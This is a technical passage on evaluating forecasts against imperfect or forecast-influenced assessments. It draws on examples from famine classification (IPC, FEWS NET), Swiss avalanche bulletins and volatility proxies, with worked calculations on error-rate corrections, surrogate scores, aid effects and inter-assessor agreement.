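Patton also examined another robust score, QLIKE. For a variance forecast $f$ it is $\log f + A/f$, and it penalises forecasts that are too low more heavily than forecasts that are too high. He used QLIKE and squared error to compare two simple forecasts of the volatility of IBM shares over 2,500 days. One was a plain average of the last 60 squared returns, and the other gave more weight to recent days. QLIKE favoured the second, significantly so with the better proxies, while squared error slightly favoured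 the first. Reschenhofer, Stark and Mangat (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, object to using only robust scores because two of them can rank the same forecasts differently. The choice between robust scores still depends on which errors matter most to the evaluator.

The protection also depends on the proxy being unbiased. In *Volatility Forecast Comparison with Biased Proxy and Related Test Statistic*, Nagata and Oya (2012) doubt that even the sums of squared intraday returns that economists commonly use are unbiased.

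### Yes-or-no assessments

Errors are rarely unbiased when the assessor records a category, because even unbiased errors in the underlying estimate can produce errors in the category that depend on the true value. Suppose an assessor's estimate of the share of people in crisis is 5 percentage points too high half the time and 5 points too low the other half. A district at 18% will be estimated at 23% or 13%. Since the cutoff for phase 3 is 20%, the assessor will wrongly declare a crisis half the time and will never err the other way. In a district at 22%, the assessor will instead miss the crisis half the time.

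Two numbers describe such an assessor. Let $a$ be the assessor's false-alarm rate, the probability of recording a crisis where there is none, and $b$ the miss rate, the probability of recording no crisis where there is one. If the true probability of a crisis is $p$, the probability that the assessor records one is

$$(1-b)p + a(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)p.$$

With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.30$, a correct forecast of 80% will appear to come true $0.05 + 0.65 \times 0.80 = 57\%$ of the time:

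| True probability of crisis | How often the assessor records one |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 11.5% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 57% |
| 100% | 70% |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster will look overconfident when judged against the assessments. Her probabilities below $a/(a+b)$, here about 14%, will seem too low, and those above it too high. If she believes 80%, she will get the best average score by reporting 57%. This improves her average Brier score against the assessments from 0.298 to 0.245, but worsens it against the truth from 0.160 to 0.213. The earlier algebra applies because the Brier score is a squared error. The assessor's average error at this probability is −0.23, which favours lower forecasts.

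Agreement rates can also mislead. If 10 of 100 districts are truly in crisis, a forecaster who warns about all 10 and raises 4 false alarms is right about 96 districts. A second forecaster, who warns about only 5 of the 10 and raises no false alarms, is right about 95. With the same assessor, the first can expect to agree with about 88.9 of the assessments and the second with 90.5. The less accurate forecaster scores higher because he and the assessor both overlook crises.

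This reversal cannot happen with yes-or-no forecasts if the two error rates are equal ($a = b$) and below one half. A forecaster who is right in a share $T$ of districts will then agree with the assessor in a share $a + (1-2a)T$. With $a = 0.10$, true rates of 90% and 80% appear as 82% and 74%, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. Few assessors will have equal error rates, because a false alarm and a missed crisis have different consequences for them.

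### Correcting the score

An evaluator who knows $a$ and $b$ can undo the distortion. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, adapted a method that machine-learning researchers use to train models on unreliable labels. Let $S_1$ be the ordinary score a forecast would get if the crisis happened and $S_0$ the score if it did not. The evaluator replaces them with

$$R_1 = \frac{(1-a)S_1 - bS_0}{1-a-b} \quad \text{if the assessor records a crisis,}$$

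$$R_0 = \frac{(1-b)S_0 - aS_1}{1-a-b} \quad \text{if the assessor records none.}$$

For a forecast of 80%, the Brier scores are $S_1 = 0.04$ and $S_0 = 0.64$. With the same error rates as before,

$$R_1 = \frac{0.95 \times 0.04 - 0.30 \times 0.64}{0.65} \approx -0.237, \qquad R_0 = \frac{0.70 \times 0.64 - 0.05 \times 0.04}{0.65} \approx 0.686.$$

If there was a crisis, the assessor records it 70% of the time, so the corrected score averages $0.7 \times (-0.237) + 0.3 \times 0.686 = 0.04$. This is $S_1$, the score the forecast would get if it were scored against the truth. If there was no crisis, the assessor still records one 5% of the time, and the average is $0.05 \times (-0.237) + 0.95 \times 0.686 = 0.64$, which is $S_0$. Over many such cases, the honest forecast of 80% averages 0.160 and the strategic forecast of 57% averages 0.213, the same as if both were scored against the truth.

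A single corrected score means little. A Brier score cannot be negative, yet $R_1$ is, because the correction over-rewards some forecasts to make up for others that the assessor's mistakes have penalised. This makes the scores more variable, and Liu and colleagues give the variance as

$$\frac{r(1-r)}{(1-a-b)^2}(S_1-S_0)^2,$$

where $r$ is the probability that the assessor records a crisis. As $a+b$ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero. The next table keeps the forecast and the true probability at 80% and makes the assessor worse. Its last column shows how many independent forecasts the evaluator would need for the average score to have a standard error of 0.05.

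| $a$ | $b$ | Score if assessor records a crisis | Score if assessor records none | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.64 | about 23 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.24 | 0.69 | about 84 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.99 | 0.73 | about 260 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | −10.76 | 1.24 | about 4,700 |

When $a+b$ is exactly 1, the assessor is as likely to record a crisis where there is none as where there is one, so the assessment carries no information and no formula can recover any. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018), an earlier version of the work, describes a mechanism that scores every forecaster zero when its estimate of $a+b$ is too close to 1.

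The correction also needs the right error rates. If the evaluator believed that $b$ was 0.15 when it was really 0.30, the forecast with the best corrected score would be $(0.57-0.05)/(1-0.05-0.15) = 65\%$, which is better than 57% but still wrong. A single pair of rates is also inadequate if assessors miss more crises in war zones than elsewhere. Finally, the method assumes that, given the truth, the assessor's errors are independent of what the forecaster knew. This assumption may fail if the assessor has read the forecast.

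*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that asked forecasters how reliable scientific claims were. It used surrogate scores to give them a reason to answer honestly on questions that would never resolve. The paper calls finding a substitute for the truth that has known error rates "the remaining challenge". Evaluators of famine warnings can use later assessments as the substitute, but would have to estimate the error rates separately.

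### A tendency to undercount hunger

*Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, published in *Nature Food* in 2025, found that the IPC tends to underestimate the number of people in crisis. The IPC itself had asked for an evaluation in 2021, according to the University of Illinois' *Global measures consistently underestimate food insecurity*. As part of the same research, Erin Lentz, Hope Michelson and two colleagues interviewed 21 people who worked for the IPC or used its assessments, and found a widespread belief that it exaggerated this number. One donor pointed out that working groups had a reason to do so, since higher numbers might bring in more money.

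Part of the evidence comes from a bunching test, which economists also use to look for taxpayers who keep their reported income just under a tax threshold. Most working groups round the share of people in phase 3 or worse to the nearest 5%. The researchers counted how many areas fell at each step in 9,394 assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the steps around the 20% cutoff one at a time, to estimate how many areas would have fallen there without the cutoff.

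At 15%, the last step before an area counts as in crisis, there were 46% more areas than the curve predicted. There were 3% fewer than predicted at 20%, 15% fewer at 25% and 19% fewer at 30%. Only the shortfall at 20% was not statistically significant. The total shortfall above the cutoff roughly matched the surplus below it. If working groups had been inflating their figures to attract aid, the surplus should have been at 20% or just above.

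This test assumes only that hunger does not naturally cluster just below an administrative threshold, so it can be used without knowing the truth. But it covers a narrow range. It does not support the claim in the manuscript's discussion that 46% of locations now in phase 2 should probably be in phase 3 or above. A surplus of 46% over the expected number means that about 32% of the areas at 15% are surplus (46 out of every 146), and the test gives no reason to move areas at 5% or 10%.

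To estimate how many people the IPC misses overall, the researchers turned to the surveys behind the assessments, which they had for 1,849 areas in 15 countries. Each indicator, such as the diet score or the hunger scale, implies its own share of people in phase 3 or worse. The researchers built one comparison distribution from the plain average of the available indicators in each area, and another from whichever indicator was worst:

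| Basis of the estimate | People in phase 3 or worse | Excess over the IPC's figure |
|---|---|---|
| IPC working groups | 226.9 million | |
| Average of the indicators | 293.1 million | 29.2% |
| Worst indicator | 488.2 million | 115.2% |

The researchers prefer the average of the indicators and treat the worst indicator as an upper bound. Measured against the average, the working groups missed 66.2 million people in crisis, more than one in five. Their figures were lower than the average in most areas, by up to 40 percentage points. The researchers roughly estimate that bunching, in which areas are shifted across the cutoff, explains only about 6.5% of the people missed.

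The evidence that depends least on assumptions explains the smallest part of the undercount. The rest depends on treating the average indicator as the standard. The IPC trains its analysts not to simply average the indicators, because some suit a place better than others. The researchers reply that the working groups weight indicators inconsistently, even within one country, and they show that dropping any single indicator leaves the result unchanged. That rules out one bad indicator as the cause, but several could still overstate hunger together. The researchers accept that nobody can observe people's true food insecurity, so strictly they have measured the difference between two proxies for it. They also accept that their average may be too high in some countries and that they cannot identify which populations the IPC missed.

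It is also unclear why working groups would lean low. They may lower their figures because they expect food aid to arrive, but the researchers could test this only in Afghanistan, where the evidence was weak. They found clearer evidence that the groups tended to go further below the average when the indicators conflicted more. Kathy Baylis, one of the researchers, told UC Santa Barbara that the groups "undercount" when in doubt because they worry about being accused of exaggeration.

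If she is right, the IPC's bias is largest where conditions are hardest to assess, and scoring forecasts against IPC assessments will favour forecasters who also lower their numbers when in doubt. Subtracting a fixed amount from every forecast would not correct for this, because the bias varies.

### Undercounting and the apparent over-projection of famine

Most of the apparent errors in the FEWS NET and IPC projections for Somalia were overestimates. Undercounting in the later assessments would make correct projections look too high, but given the numbers, it is unlikely to explain all of these errors.

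Undercounting the people in crisis changes a district's phase only if the district is close enough to the 20% cutoff for phase 3. If the assessor records 22.6% too few people everywhere, a district where half the population is in crisis comes out at about 39%, which is still phase 3. Only districts with a true share between 20% and roughly 26% drop below the cutoff. The bunching test suggests a similar limit. If a tenth of all areas are at the 15% step and 32% of those belong above the cutoff, about 3% of all areas are in the wrong phase for this reason. FEWS NET's projections for Somalia averaged 0.17 of a phase above its assessments. Undercounting could explain that whole gap only if about one assessment in six were a full phase too low.

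FEWS NET also makes its own assessments, and the *Nature Food* study examined the IPC's. For the IPC in Somalia, projections averaged only 0.02 of a phase above the later assessments. If its working groups undercounted the present but projected the future without bias, that gap should be wider. One explanation is that they lean low in both. The evaluator sees the difference

$$f - A = (f-Y) - e,$$

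and if the projection contains the same error as the assessment, the error cancels out.

The undercounting explanation fits the severe phases worst. Projections of phase 4 in Somalia looked too high more often than they looked right, but *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* found no undercounting of people in phase 4 or worse. That comparison relied on fewer indicators, because some have no cutoffs for the higher phases, but it doesn't support the idea that the projections looked too high because assessors undercounted.

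Undercounting probably accounts for some of the over-projection between phases 2 and 3. To find out how much, an evaluator could score the projections for the same districts and months against both the official phases and the phases implied by the average indicators. If the excess of high projections were much smaller against the average, that would suggest the assessors' undercounting caused much of it, though only as far as one trusts the average. Few people can run this test, because the countries in the IPC own the survey data and did not allow the researchers to publish it.

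## Forecasts that influence their own check

A published warning can change the evidence that an evaluator later uses to judge it. An assessor who has read the warning may move his judgment towards it, which makes the forecaster look more accurate than she is. This creates dependence, a link between the forecast and the assessor's error. People may also act on the warning, for example by sending aid, and reduce the harm. The forecaster may then unfairly look like an alarmist, even if the assessor describes the district perfectly.

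### When the assessor has read the forecast

Suppose an assessor has to estimate the share of a district's people who are in crisis. Fresh evidence, such as a new household survey, points to $x$, and the forecast was $f$. If he gives the forecast a weight of $w$ and the evidence the rest, he records

$$A = wf + (1-w)x.$$

The forecast then misses his assessment by

$$f - A = (1-w)(f-x),$$

so its squared error is $(1-w)^2$ times what it would have been if he had used only the fresh evidence. At $w = 0.3$, the measured error is 49% of its proper size. At $w = 0.5$ it is a quarter. An assessor with no fresh evidence at all might simply repeat the forecast, and then every forecast looks perfect.

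The problem is worse when the assessor has read only one of two competing forecasts. Suppose the true share is 30% and the survey also finds 30%. The assessor has read a forecast of 40% but not the rival forecast of 22%. He gives the forecast he read a weight of $w = 0.3$ and records 33%. The 22% forecast is closer to the truth, with a squared error of 64 compared with 100 for the 40% forecast. Measured against the assessment, however, its squared error is 121, compared with 49 for the 40% forecast.

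An assessor may have good reason to use the forecast. Suppose forecasts are typically off by 8 percentage points and surveys by 6, and their errors are unrelated and average zero. The most accurate way to combine them gives the forecast a weight of $36/(36+64) = 0.36$ and cuts the assessor's typical error from 6 points to 4.8. But when the forecast is checked against this combined estimate, its mean squared error appears to be 41, when it is really 64. Checked against the survey alone, it appears to be 100, because the survey's noise adds 36, but an evaluator who knows how noisy surveys are can subtract that. An aid agency should therefore prefer the combined estimate, while an evaluator should prefer the survey, even though it is less accurate.

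When forecasts are categories, the assessor is more likely to copy the forecast than to average it with the evidence. If he would have agreed with a share $T$ of forecasts on the evidence alone, and he copies the forecast in a share $c$ of cases, his agreement rate rises to $T + c(1-T)$. For example, copying one forecast in five raises the agreement rate from 70% to 76%.

### Avalanche bulletins

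The WSL Institute for Snow and Avalanche Research (SLF) publishes a bulletin that rates avalanche danger in every part of the Swiss Alps from level 1 (low) to 5 (very high). The level summarises how easily avalanches will release, how many there will be and how large they will be. No instrument can measure it, so trained observers, many of them mountain guides, report their own estimate of the local level on the same day.

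Techel and Schweizer (2017), in *On using local avalanche danger level estimates for regional forecast verification*, compared about 9,500 local danger estimates made by observers over nine winters with the morning bulletin. The two agreed 76% of the time. The bulletin was higher than the observer's estimate in 20% of cases and lower in 4%. Where a region had several observers and all or most of them agreed, the bulletin matched them 85% of the time. When Techel and Schweizer allowed for disagreement among observers, and for observers reporting more often on dangerous days, the agreement rate fell to 71%, give or take 8 points.

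Some of the mismatches may not be errors in the bulletin, because an observer judges an area of perhaps 10 to 25 square kilometres, whereas the bulletin describes areas that average about 7,000. But Techel and Schweizer acknowledge that observers have probably read the bulletin before they set out, and consider the usual requirements for a fair check, including independence, "almost impossible" to meet. If observers copied the bulletin in one case out of ten, the agreement rate in the remaining cases would be 73% rather than 76%. If they copied it in one out of five, it would be 70%. The bulletin would also be too high in more than 20% of the remaining cases.

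Nobody has measured how much the observers copy. They clearly don't do it all the time, since a quarter of their estimates differ from the bulletin, but some groups differ from it less than others:

| Observers | Agreement with the bulletin |
|---|---|
| On the valley floor | 87% |
| In ski areas | 82% |
| SLF's own forecasters | 80% |
| All observers after a day in the backcountry | 76% |

Techel and Schweizer suggest that these groups may know their area particularly well or may anchor on the forecast. Anchoring seems plausible for people on the valley floor, because they see less of the snow than someone who has spent the day skiing and so have less evidence of their own to weigh against the bulletin.

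Comparisons between nearby observers also give ambiguous evidence. Pairs of observers 10 to 20 km apart disagreed 30% of the time when the bulletin gave both places the same level and description, and 49% when it gave them different levels. The researchers take this as a sign that forecasters had drawn the borders in the bulletin in roughly the right places, but the same pattern would appear if observers each leaned towards the forecast for their own side.

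Rudi Mair, head of the Tyrolean warning service in neighbouring Austria, says that observers often lower their estimates only after the bulletin has lowered the danger level (reported by Hartl, 2017, in *World of Science*). His remark is second-hand and comes without figures, and the Swiss observers don't entirely fit it. On days when the Swiss bulletin left the level unchanged, they rated the danger lower than the bulletin 21% of the time, so many of them did not wait for the bulletin to change. They did agree with the bulletin much more often when it had just lowered the level (86%) than when it had just raised it (61%). This suggests that they followed the bulletin, but forecasters often lower the level because of what observers reported the day before, so the observers may instead have influenced the bulletin.

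Observers can also influence each other. *Variations in individual danger level estimates within the same forecast region* (Techel, Dürr and Schweizer, 2016) compared 1,120 pairs of estimates. Observers agreed in 81% of pairs when both used a network that let them see each other's reports, and in 77% when they could not. The difference was not statistically significant, and the people who used the two networks may have differed in other ways.

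Observers can make the same error even when they judge independently. On 31 December 2014, two mountain guides and two SLF forecasters near Davos all judged the avalanche danger to be level 3, the same level as in the bulletin. Visibility had been poor until late in the afternoon. When the sky cleared the next day, observers saw numerous avalanches, some of them large, and the warning service later revised the level to 4. An evaluation based on the four assessments from 31 December would have counted the bulletin as correct.

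The bulletin's accuracy could exceed the 78% rate at which observers in the same region agreed with one another, though Techel and Schweizer doubt this. If only two levels are possible and each observer is right 88% of the time, with unrelated errors, two observers will agree in about 79% of cases ($0.88^2 + 0.12^2$), but a perfect bulletin will agree with each of them in 88%. The 78% may also be too high, because the observers had read the same bulletin.

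### When the forecast is part of the standard

For some purposes SLF combines the bulletin with the observers' estimates. *Re-analyzed regional avalanche danger levels in Switzerland* (Techel, 2023) describes a set of "quality-checked" danger levels. Since the winter of 2020/21, when only one observer has reported from a region after a day in the field, the data set includes the case if the observer and the bulletin agree and normally leaves it out if they don't. If they agreed in 76 of 100 such cases, the data set would include those 76 and leave out the other 24, and a bulletin scored against the remaining cases would be right 100% of the time.

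The rule helps find cases where the danger level is probably correct, since two matching judgments are more reliable than one. SLF has used such quality-checked levels to train a computer model of avalanche danger. But these levels are a poor test of the bulletin and of any model trained to imitate it.

Medical researchers call this problem incorporation bias. If a panel of doctors diagnoses patients partly from a new blood test, and researchers then judge the test by those diagnoses, the test will look more accurate than it is. The effect is strongest when a patient's symptoms are unclear, because the panel then relies most on the test. The usual precaution is to have the panel make its diagnoses without seeing the test result.

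Weather centres have a milder version of this problem. They start each forecast from an "analysis", an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere made by correcting an earlier short forecast with new observations. In the formula above, the short forecast is $f$ and the observations are $x$. Where observations are plentiful, $w$ is small, but over remote oceans it can be much larger. If a centre's model is too warm there, its analysis will tend to be too warm as well, and the centre may miss the error when it scores its three-day forecasts against its own analysis. Centres therefore also check their forecasts against readings from weather balloons and ground stations.

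### Scoring against avalanches

SLF's researchers have since found a way to check the bulletin without asking anyone for a danger level. *Can model-based avalanche forecasts match the discriminatory skill of human danger-level forecasts?* (Techel, Purves and colleagues, 2025) compared the bulletin and three computer models with 2,977 natural and 1,223 human-triggered avalanches that people recorded over three winters.

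A list of avalanches is not enough to judge the forecasts, because nobody records all the slopes where nothing happened. The researchers chose 709 reference points across the Swiss Alps and looked up the forecast for each point on each day. They divided the number of avalanches at each forecast level by the number of times that level applied at the reference points. If 2 avalanches occurred at a level that applied 1,000 times, and 4 at a level that applied 100 times, the ratios are 0.002 and 0.04, so avalanches were 20 times as frequent at the second level. If the forecasts are good, the ratio should rise steeply from one level to the next.

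The bulletin divides most levels into sub-levels, and the researchers divided each model's predictions into equally common steps. The table shows the median factor by which avalanches became more frequent from one step to the next. The bulletin's figures vary because the researchers compared the bulletin with each model separately, on slightly different sets of days. The models' ranges run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

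| Avalanches | Bulletin | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 2.20 to 2.26 | 1.63 to 2.07 |
| Triggered by people | 1.53 to 1.67 | 1.46 to 1.48 |

The human forecasters did slightly better than the models, and the difference was statistically significant in most comparisons. But the forecasters had seen the models' predictions before writing the bulletin, while the models had no access to the forecasters' judgments or field reports. Scoring both against avalanches avoids relying on an assessor influenced by the bulletin, but it cannot show how well the forecasters would have done without the models.

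An earlier version of the test, in *Human vs. Machine* (Techel, Helfenstein and colleagues, 2024), compared 244 avalanches that people had triggered in the winter of 2023/24 with 3,173 points where people had skied safely, taken from GPS tracks that ski tourers had uploaded to a website. One model did a little better than the bulletin on the same data (median factor 1.82 against 1.56), and another did a little worse (1.58 against 1.75). Neither difference was significant.

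Florian Herla, who reviewed a preprint of the 2025 study, pointed out that a skier can cross an unstable slope without triggering an avalanche, especially when the weak layer lies deep, and that traffic on popular routes changes the snow. In *Response to review by Florian Herla*, Techel accepted that the tracks were uncertain evidence, but thought it unlikely that people caught in avalanches would upload their tracks. The published study uses the reference points instead of the tracks.

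Herla raised another objection, which also applies to the published study. The researchers divided the models' predictions into classes that matched the frequency of the human sub-levels, so the comparison is not fully independent and might limit how well the models can score. He suggested adding artificial errors to the bulletin, and separately to the models, to see whether the method would always prevent the models from outscoring the human forecasts. Techel declined because this would complicate an already complex paper, and added confidence intervals instead. Those show how much chance could have affected the results, but not whether the method limits the models' scores.

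### Keeping the assessor independent

The most direct remedy is to use assessors who have not seen the forecast. This would be dangerous for avalanches, since a guide who skips the bulletin puts herself and her clients at risk. It would be safer for famine, where a working group could record its classification from the survey data before anyone opened the old projection. However, analysts who have followed a country for years will often remember what they or their colleagues predicted.

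An evaluator could also measure the influence instead of trying to remove it, by showing the projections to only a randomly chosen half of the working groups. If the groups that saw them agreed with 76% of projections and the others with 70%, seeing the projections turned about 6 of every 30 would-be disagreements into agreements, a copying rate of 20%. She could use that rate to correct older agreement rates from similar groups.

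Having a different institution do the assessment removes the temptation to protect one's own forecast, but it doesn't help if the new assessors have also read the forecast. In Techel and Schweizer's data, SLF's staff as a whole agreed with the bulletin 74% of the time and other observers 76%. The small group who write the bulletin agreed 80% of the time, perhaps only because they know more about the snow.

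For famine, an evaluator could score each warning system's projections against the other's assessments. FEWS NET and the IPC have each matched a little over 60% of their own projections in Somalia, but those figures say nothing about how much each system's projections benefit from being judged by the people who made them. Invented numbers show how cross-scoring would help:

| Projections by | Agreement with FEWS NET's assessments | Agreement with the IPC's assessments |
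|---|---|---|
| FEWS NET | 62% | 54% |
| IPC | 56% | 64% |

Each system's projections score higher than the other's when checked against its own assessments. The two scores against a system's own assessments add up to 126, and the two against the other system's assessments add up to 110. If each score is the sum of the projections' quality, the leniency of the assessments and any advantage from being checked against the same system's assessments, the two systems' advantages total 16 points. If they are equal, at 8 points each, removing them leaves the IPC's projections 2 points ahead against either set of assessments.

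The table cannot show whether the home advantages are equal. If FEWS NET's were 4 points and the IPC's 12, FEWS NET's projections would be 2 points ahead instead. The two systems may also interpret the same phase differently, which could create a home advantage even without influence, because a projection will fit its own system's interpretation better.

The two systems are also not fully separate. FEWS NET is one of the IPC's partners, its analysts take part in some IPC working groups, and both systems draw on many of the same surveys. If a shared survey misses the hungriest villages, both systems will miss them, and cross-scoring won't reveal the error. In Somalia, the evaluator would also have few dates on which one system's projection lines up with the other's assessment. Cross-scoring still costs little because it needs no new fieldwork. If each system's projections scored much better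 against its own assessments than against the other's, that would be a good reason to distrust the higher scores.

Partial but independent observations may be the best option where they exist. The avalanche records are an example, and a nutrition survey by a team that has not seen the projection could serve for famine. Noise in such observations is acceptable if it is unrelated to the forecasts, because it then doesn't change which forecaster has the lower squared error on average. The observations can also be incomplete, provided the gaps don't depend on the forecast. If observers look harder for avalanches after a high warning, they will find more, and the bulletin will look better than it is. Automatic detection by radar would reduce that risk for natural avalanches, though Techel, Purves and colleagues note that the systems detect some types and sizes better than others.

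### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In Techel, Purves and colleagues' data, avalanches triggered by people became more frequent with each step of the avalanche bulletin until the highest, level 4, where they became less frequent. The researchers think this is probably because skiers changed their behaviour when SLF published a level 4 warning. The models' predictions, which skiers never saw, showed no such drop. An evaluator who looked only at accidents might conclude that the forecasters could not recognise the most dangerous days.

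The GPS tracks partly correct for this, because they show how many people were out. In *Human vs. Machine*, at most 1% of the track points fell in the highest danger category. But the tracks don't correct for skiers who go out and choose gentler slopes.

Famine warnings are meant to prompt aid that keeps the forecast from coming true. Aid organisations use the IPC's analyses to allocate more than $6 billion a year, according to UC Santa Barbara. Hope Michelson's remark that correct and effective assessments are "always wrong" describes what happens if that aid prevents the predicted crisis. "Always" is too strong, because aid rarely reaches everyone or prevents every crisis.

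Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 districts a 60% chance of crisis, and she is right about what would happen without aid. Aid then reaches half of the districts, chosen at random, and halves their risk:

| Districts | Number | Risk | In crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without aid | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| With aid | 50 | 30% | 15 |
| All | 100 | 45% | 45 |

A forecaster gave every district a 60% chance of crisis, but after aid arrived only 45% were in crisis, so she seems to have over-warned by 15 percentage points. A rival who said 45% for every district looks perfectly calibrated and has a better Brier score, 0.248 against her 0.270. Without aid, 60% of the districts would have been in crisis, and she would have had the better score, 0.240 against his 0.263.

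An assessor who leans on the forecast can hide some of this effect. If a forecaster warned that 40% of a district's people would be in crisis and aid brought the share down to 30%, an assessor who gave her forecast a weight of 0.3 would record 33%. The warning would look 7 points too high instead of 10. An evaluator who sees only the final gap can't tell how much the aid widened it or the assessor narrowed it.

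### Taking the aid into account

The forecaster could publish separate forecasts in advance for districts with and without aid. In the example, she would give 60% for a district that gets none and 30% for one that gets a stated amount, and the evaluator would score only the forecast that applied to the aid the district actually received. Both forecasts would be well calibrated, and her Brier score would improve to 0.225. She has to specify the amount and timing of the aid, or she can argue afterwards that it was too little or too late to count.

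On FEWS NET's maps, an exclamation mark on an area means that it would probably be at least one phase worse without current or planned humanitarian aid. An area mapped as phase 3 with the mark would probably be in phase 4 or 5 without aid. FEWS NET's analysts already include the aid they expect in their projections, so a projection of phase 4 that ended in a marked phase 3 was still too high unless more aid arrived than they had assumed. The evaluator therefore needs to know how much aid the analysts assumed and how much arrived.

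The marks are also judgments by the analysts whose projections are being tested, and nobody can observe what phase an aided area would have been in without aid. "At least one phase" doesn't specify how much worse it would have been. The marks can help an evaluator find the areas where aid probably mattered, but they don't prove that the warnings there were right.

She could instead score only the districts that received no aid. In the example this works perfectly, because 30 of the 50 unaided districts, or 60%, are in crisis. But it works only because aid went to districts at random, whereas real agencies try to send it where they think the need is greatest.

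Suppose the 60% is an average, and half of the districts have a risk of 80% and the other half 40%. Aid agencies know which are which and reach 40 of the 50 high-risk districts but only 10 of the others. Among the districts left without aid, 8 of the 10 high-risk ones and 16 of the 40 low-risk ones enter crisis. That makes 24 crises in 50 unaided districts, or 48%, so the forecaster again seems to over-warn. Her 30% forecast for aided districts also seems too low, because 36% of them are in crisis even though aid halved the risk.

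The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Fighting might keep convoys out of the worst districts, so that aid reaches only 10 of the 50 high-risk districts and 40 of the others. In that case, 72% of the unaided districts would be in crisis, and the same forecaster would seem to have warned too little.

An evaluator who knows what the agencies knew when they chose which districts to aid can correct for that choice by weighting the unaided districts. If only one in five high-risk districts goes without aid, she counts each of those five times. If four in five low-risk districts go without, she counts each of those 1.25 times. The 8 crises in unaided high-risk districts then count as 40 and the 16 in unaided low-risk districts as 20, which gives the right answer, 60 out of 100. This method fails if agencies aid every high-risk district, because no unaided ones remain to represent the rest,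 or if they acted on information she doesn't have. The best evidence would come from districts where aid failed to arrive for reasons unrelated to need, such as a budget cut that fell on districts arbitrarily.

Another approach is to estimate what the aid achieved and add it back. If the evaluator knows that aid halves the risk, the 30% crisis rate in aided districts implies 60% without aid. But the result depends heavily on the estimate:

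| Assumed effect of aid on the risk | Implied risk without aid, aided districts | Implied risk without aid, all districts |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by a third | 45% | 52.5% |
| Halves it | 60% | 60% |
| Cuts it by 60% | 75% | 67.5% |

A modest error in the assumed effect of aid is enough to make the forecaster look too alarmed or not alarmed enough. The estimate of that effect must also come from other evidence, such as trials of food aid, because an evaluator who infers it from the gap between the warnings and what followed has assumed that the warnings were right. Evaluators would need a better account of how aid responds, and UC Santa Barbara reports that Michelson and her colleagues are working on one.

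Even if nobody knows the effect of aid, the evaluator can bound how many districts would have been in crisis without it, assuming only that aid never causes a crisis. Among the 50 aided districts, the number would have been at least 15, the number now in crisis, and at most 50. Adding the 30 unaided districts in crisis gives a range of 45 to 80 of the 100 districts. That range is wide, but it rules out forecasts of 30% or 90%. If she also has good reason to believe that aid at most halves the risk, the range narrows to between 45 and 60.

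### Excuses for failed warnings

A forecaster who can always credit the response to her warning would never have to admit a mistake. The bounds limit how far she can take this. Suppose that aid reached only 10 of the 100 districts, and that 3 of those and 54 of the other 90 are in crisis. Aid can have prevented at most 7 crises, so without it there would have been between 57 and 64. If she had forecast 90%, aid could not explain the gap. (This assumes that aid to one district does not help its neighbours, for instance by lowering food prices.)

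The timing and amount of aid must also fit the claim that aid prevented the crisis. Food that arrived in May cannot explain why there was no crisis in April. Nor can a response no larger than the forecaster had assumed, because her forecast already included it. If she wants credit for prevention, she should state her assumption about aid when she issues the warning. Places that the response missed should also have fared about as badly as she predicted, allowing for why they were missed.

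An evaluator can also look at outcomes that a response cannot change. Skiers who stay at home prevent the avalanches they would have triggered, but not natural ones. In Techel, Purves and colleagues' data, natural avalanches became more frequent with each step up the bulletin's scale, which supports the view that caution among skiers, rather than poor forecasting, caused the drop at level 4. In famine forecasting, aid can affect food prices and diets but not rainfall. The rains in Somalia in late 2022 were poor but better than forecasters had expected in July, so the rainfall part of the forecast was wrong regardless of how much the aid achieved.

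## Measuring how reliable and complete the assessments are

An evaluator who knows how often an assessor makes mistakes can correct a forecaster's score for them. She can't measure that error rate directly because the truth can't be observed, but she can estimate it by having several assessors judge the same districts, checking a few districts thoroughly, or tracking how assessors revise their own figures. All of these methods need assumptions that she can only partly test.

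### Two assessors and the same districts

Suppose two analysts classify the same 100 districts without consulting each other:

| | Second analyst: crisis | Second analyst: no crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst: crisis | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| First analyst: no crisis | 9 | 77 | 86 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

They agree on 82 districts, but they would agree on most of those even if each had picked 14 crisis districts at random. Both would then say "crisis" in $0.14 \times 0.14 = 2\%$ of districts and "no crisis" in $0.86 \times 0.86 = 74\%$, which makes 76% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far they did better than that:

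$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.82 - 0.76}{1 - 0.76} = 0.25.$$

This is the skill score again, with chance agreement as the baseline.

Accurate analysts can have a low kappa when crises are rare. The table, with its kappa of 0.25, is what one would expect from two analysts who are each right 90% of the time, if 5 of the 100 districts are in crisis and the analysts' errors are unrelated. If 50 districts were in crisis, the same analysts would still agree on 82, but their kappa would be 0.64. Because kappa depends on how common crises are as well as on how good the analysts are, an evaluator shouldn't compare kappas from Uganda and Somalia.

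A high kappa can mislead too. Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014) that two people who make the same mistake still agree. One of them had helped to label names in a collection of texts, where several annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. If two famine analysts rely on a survey that left out the villages cut off by fighting, both may wrongly record phase 2, and their agreement will raise kappa. Kappa measures how well assessors reproduce each other's judgments, and it is evidence of their accuracy only if their errors are unrelated.

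### Working out error rates from the pattern of agreement

With three assessors, the evaluator can estimate how accurate each one is without knowing the truth about any district. Call them Ada, Ben and Cleo. Assume for simplicity that each is as likely to get a crisis district wrong as any other, and that, given the truth, their errors are independent. Two assessors agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $t_1$ and $t_2$, their agreement rate $r_{12}$ therefore satisfies

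$$2r_{12} - 1 = (2t_1 - 1)(2t_2 - 1).$$

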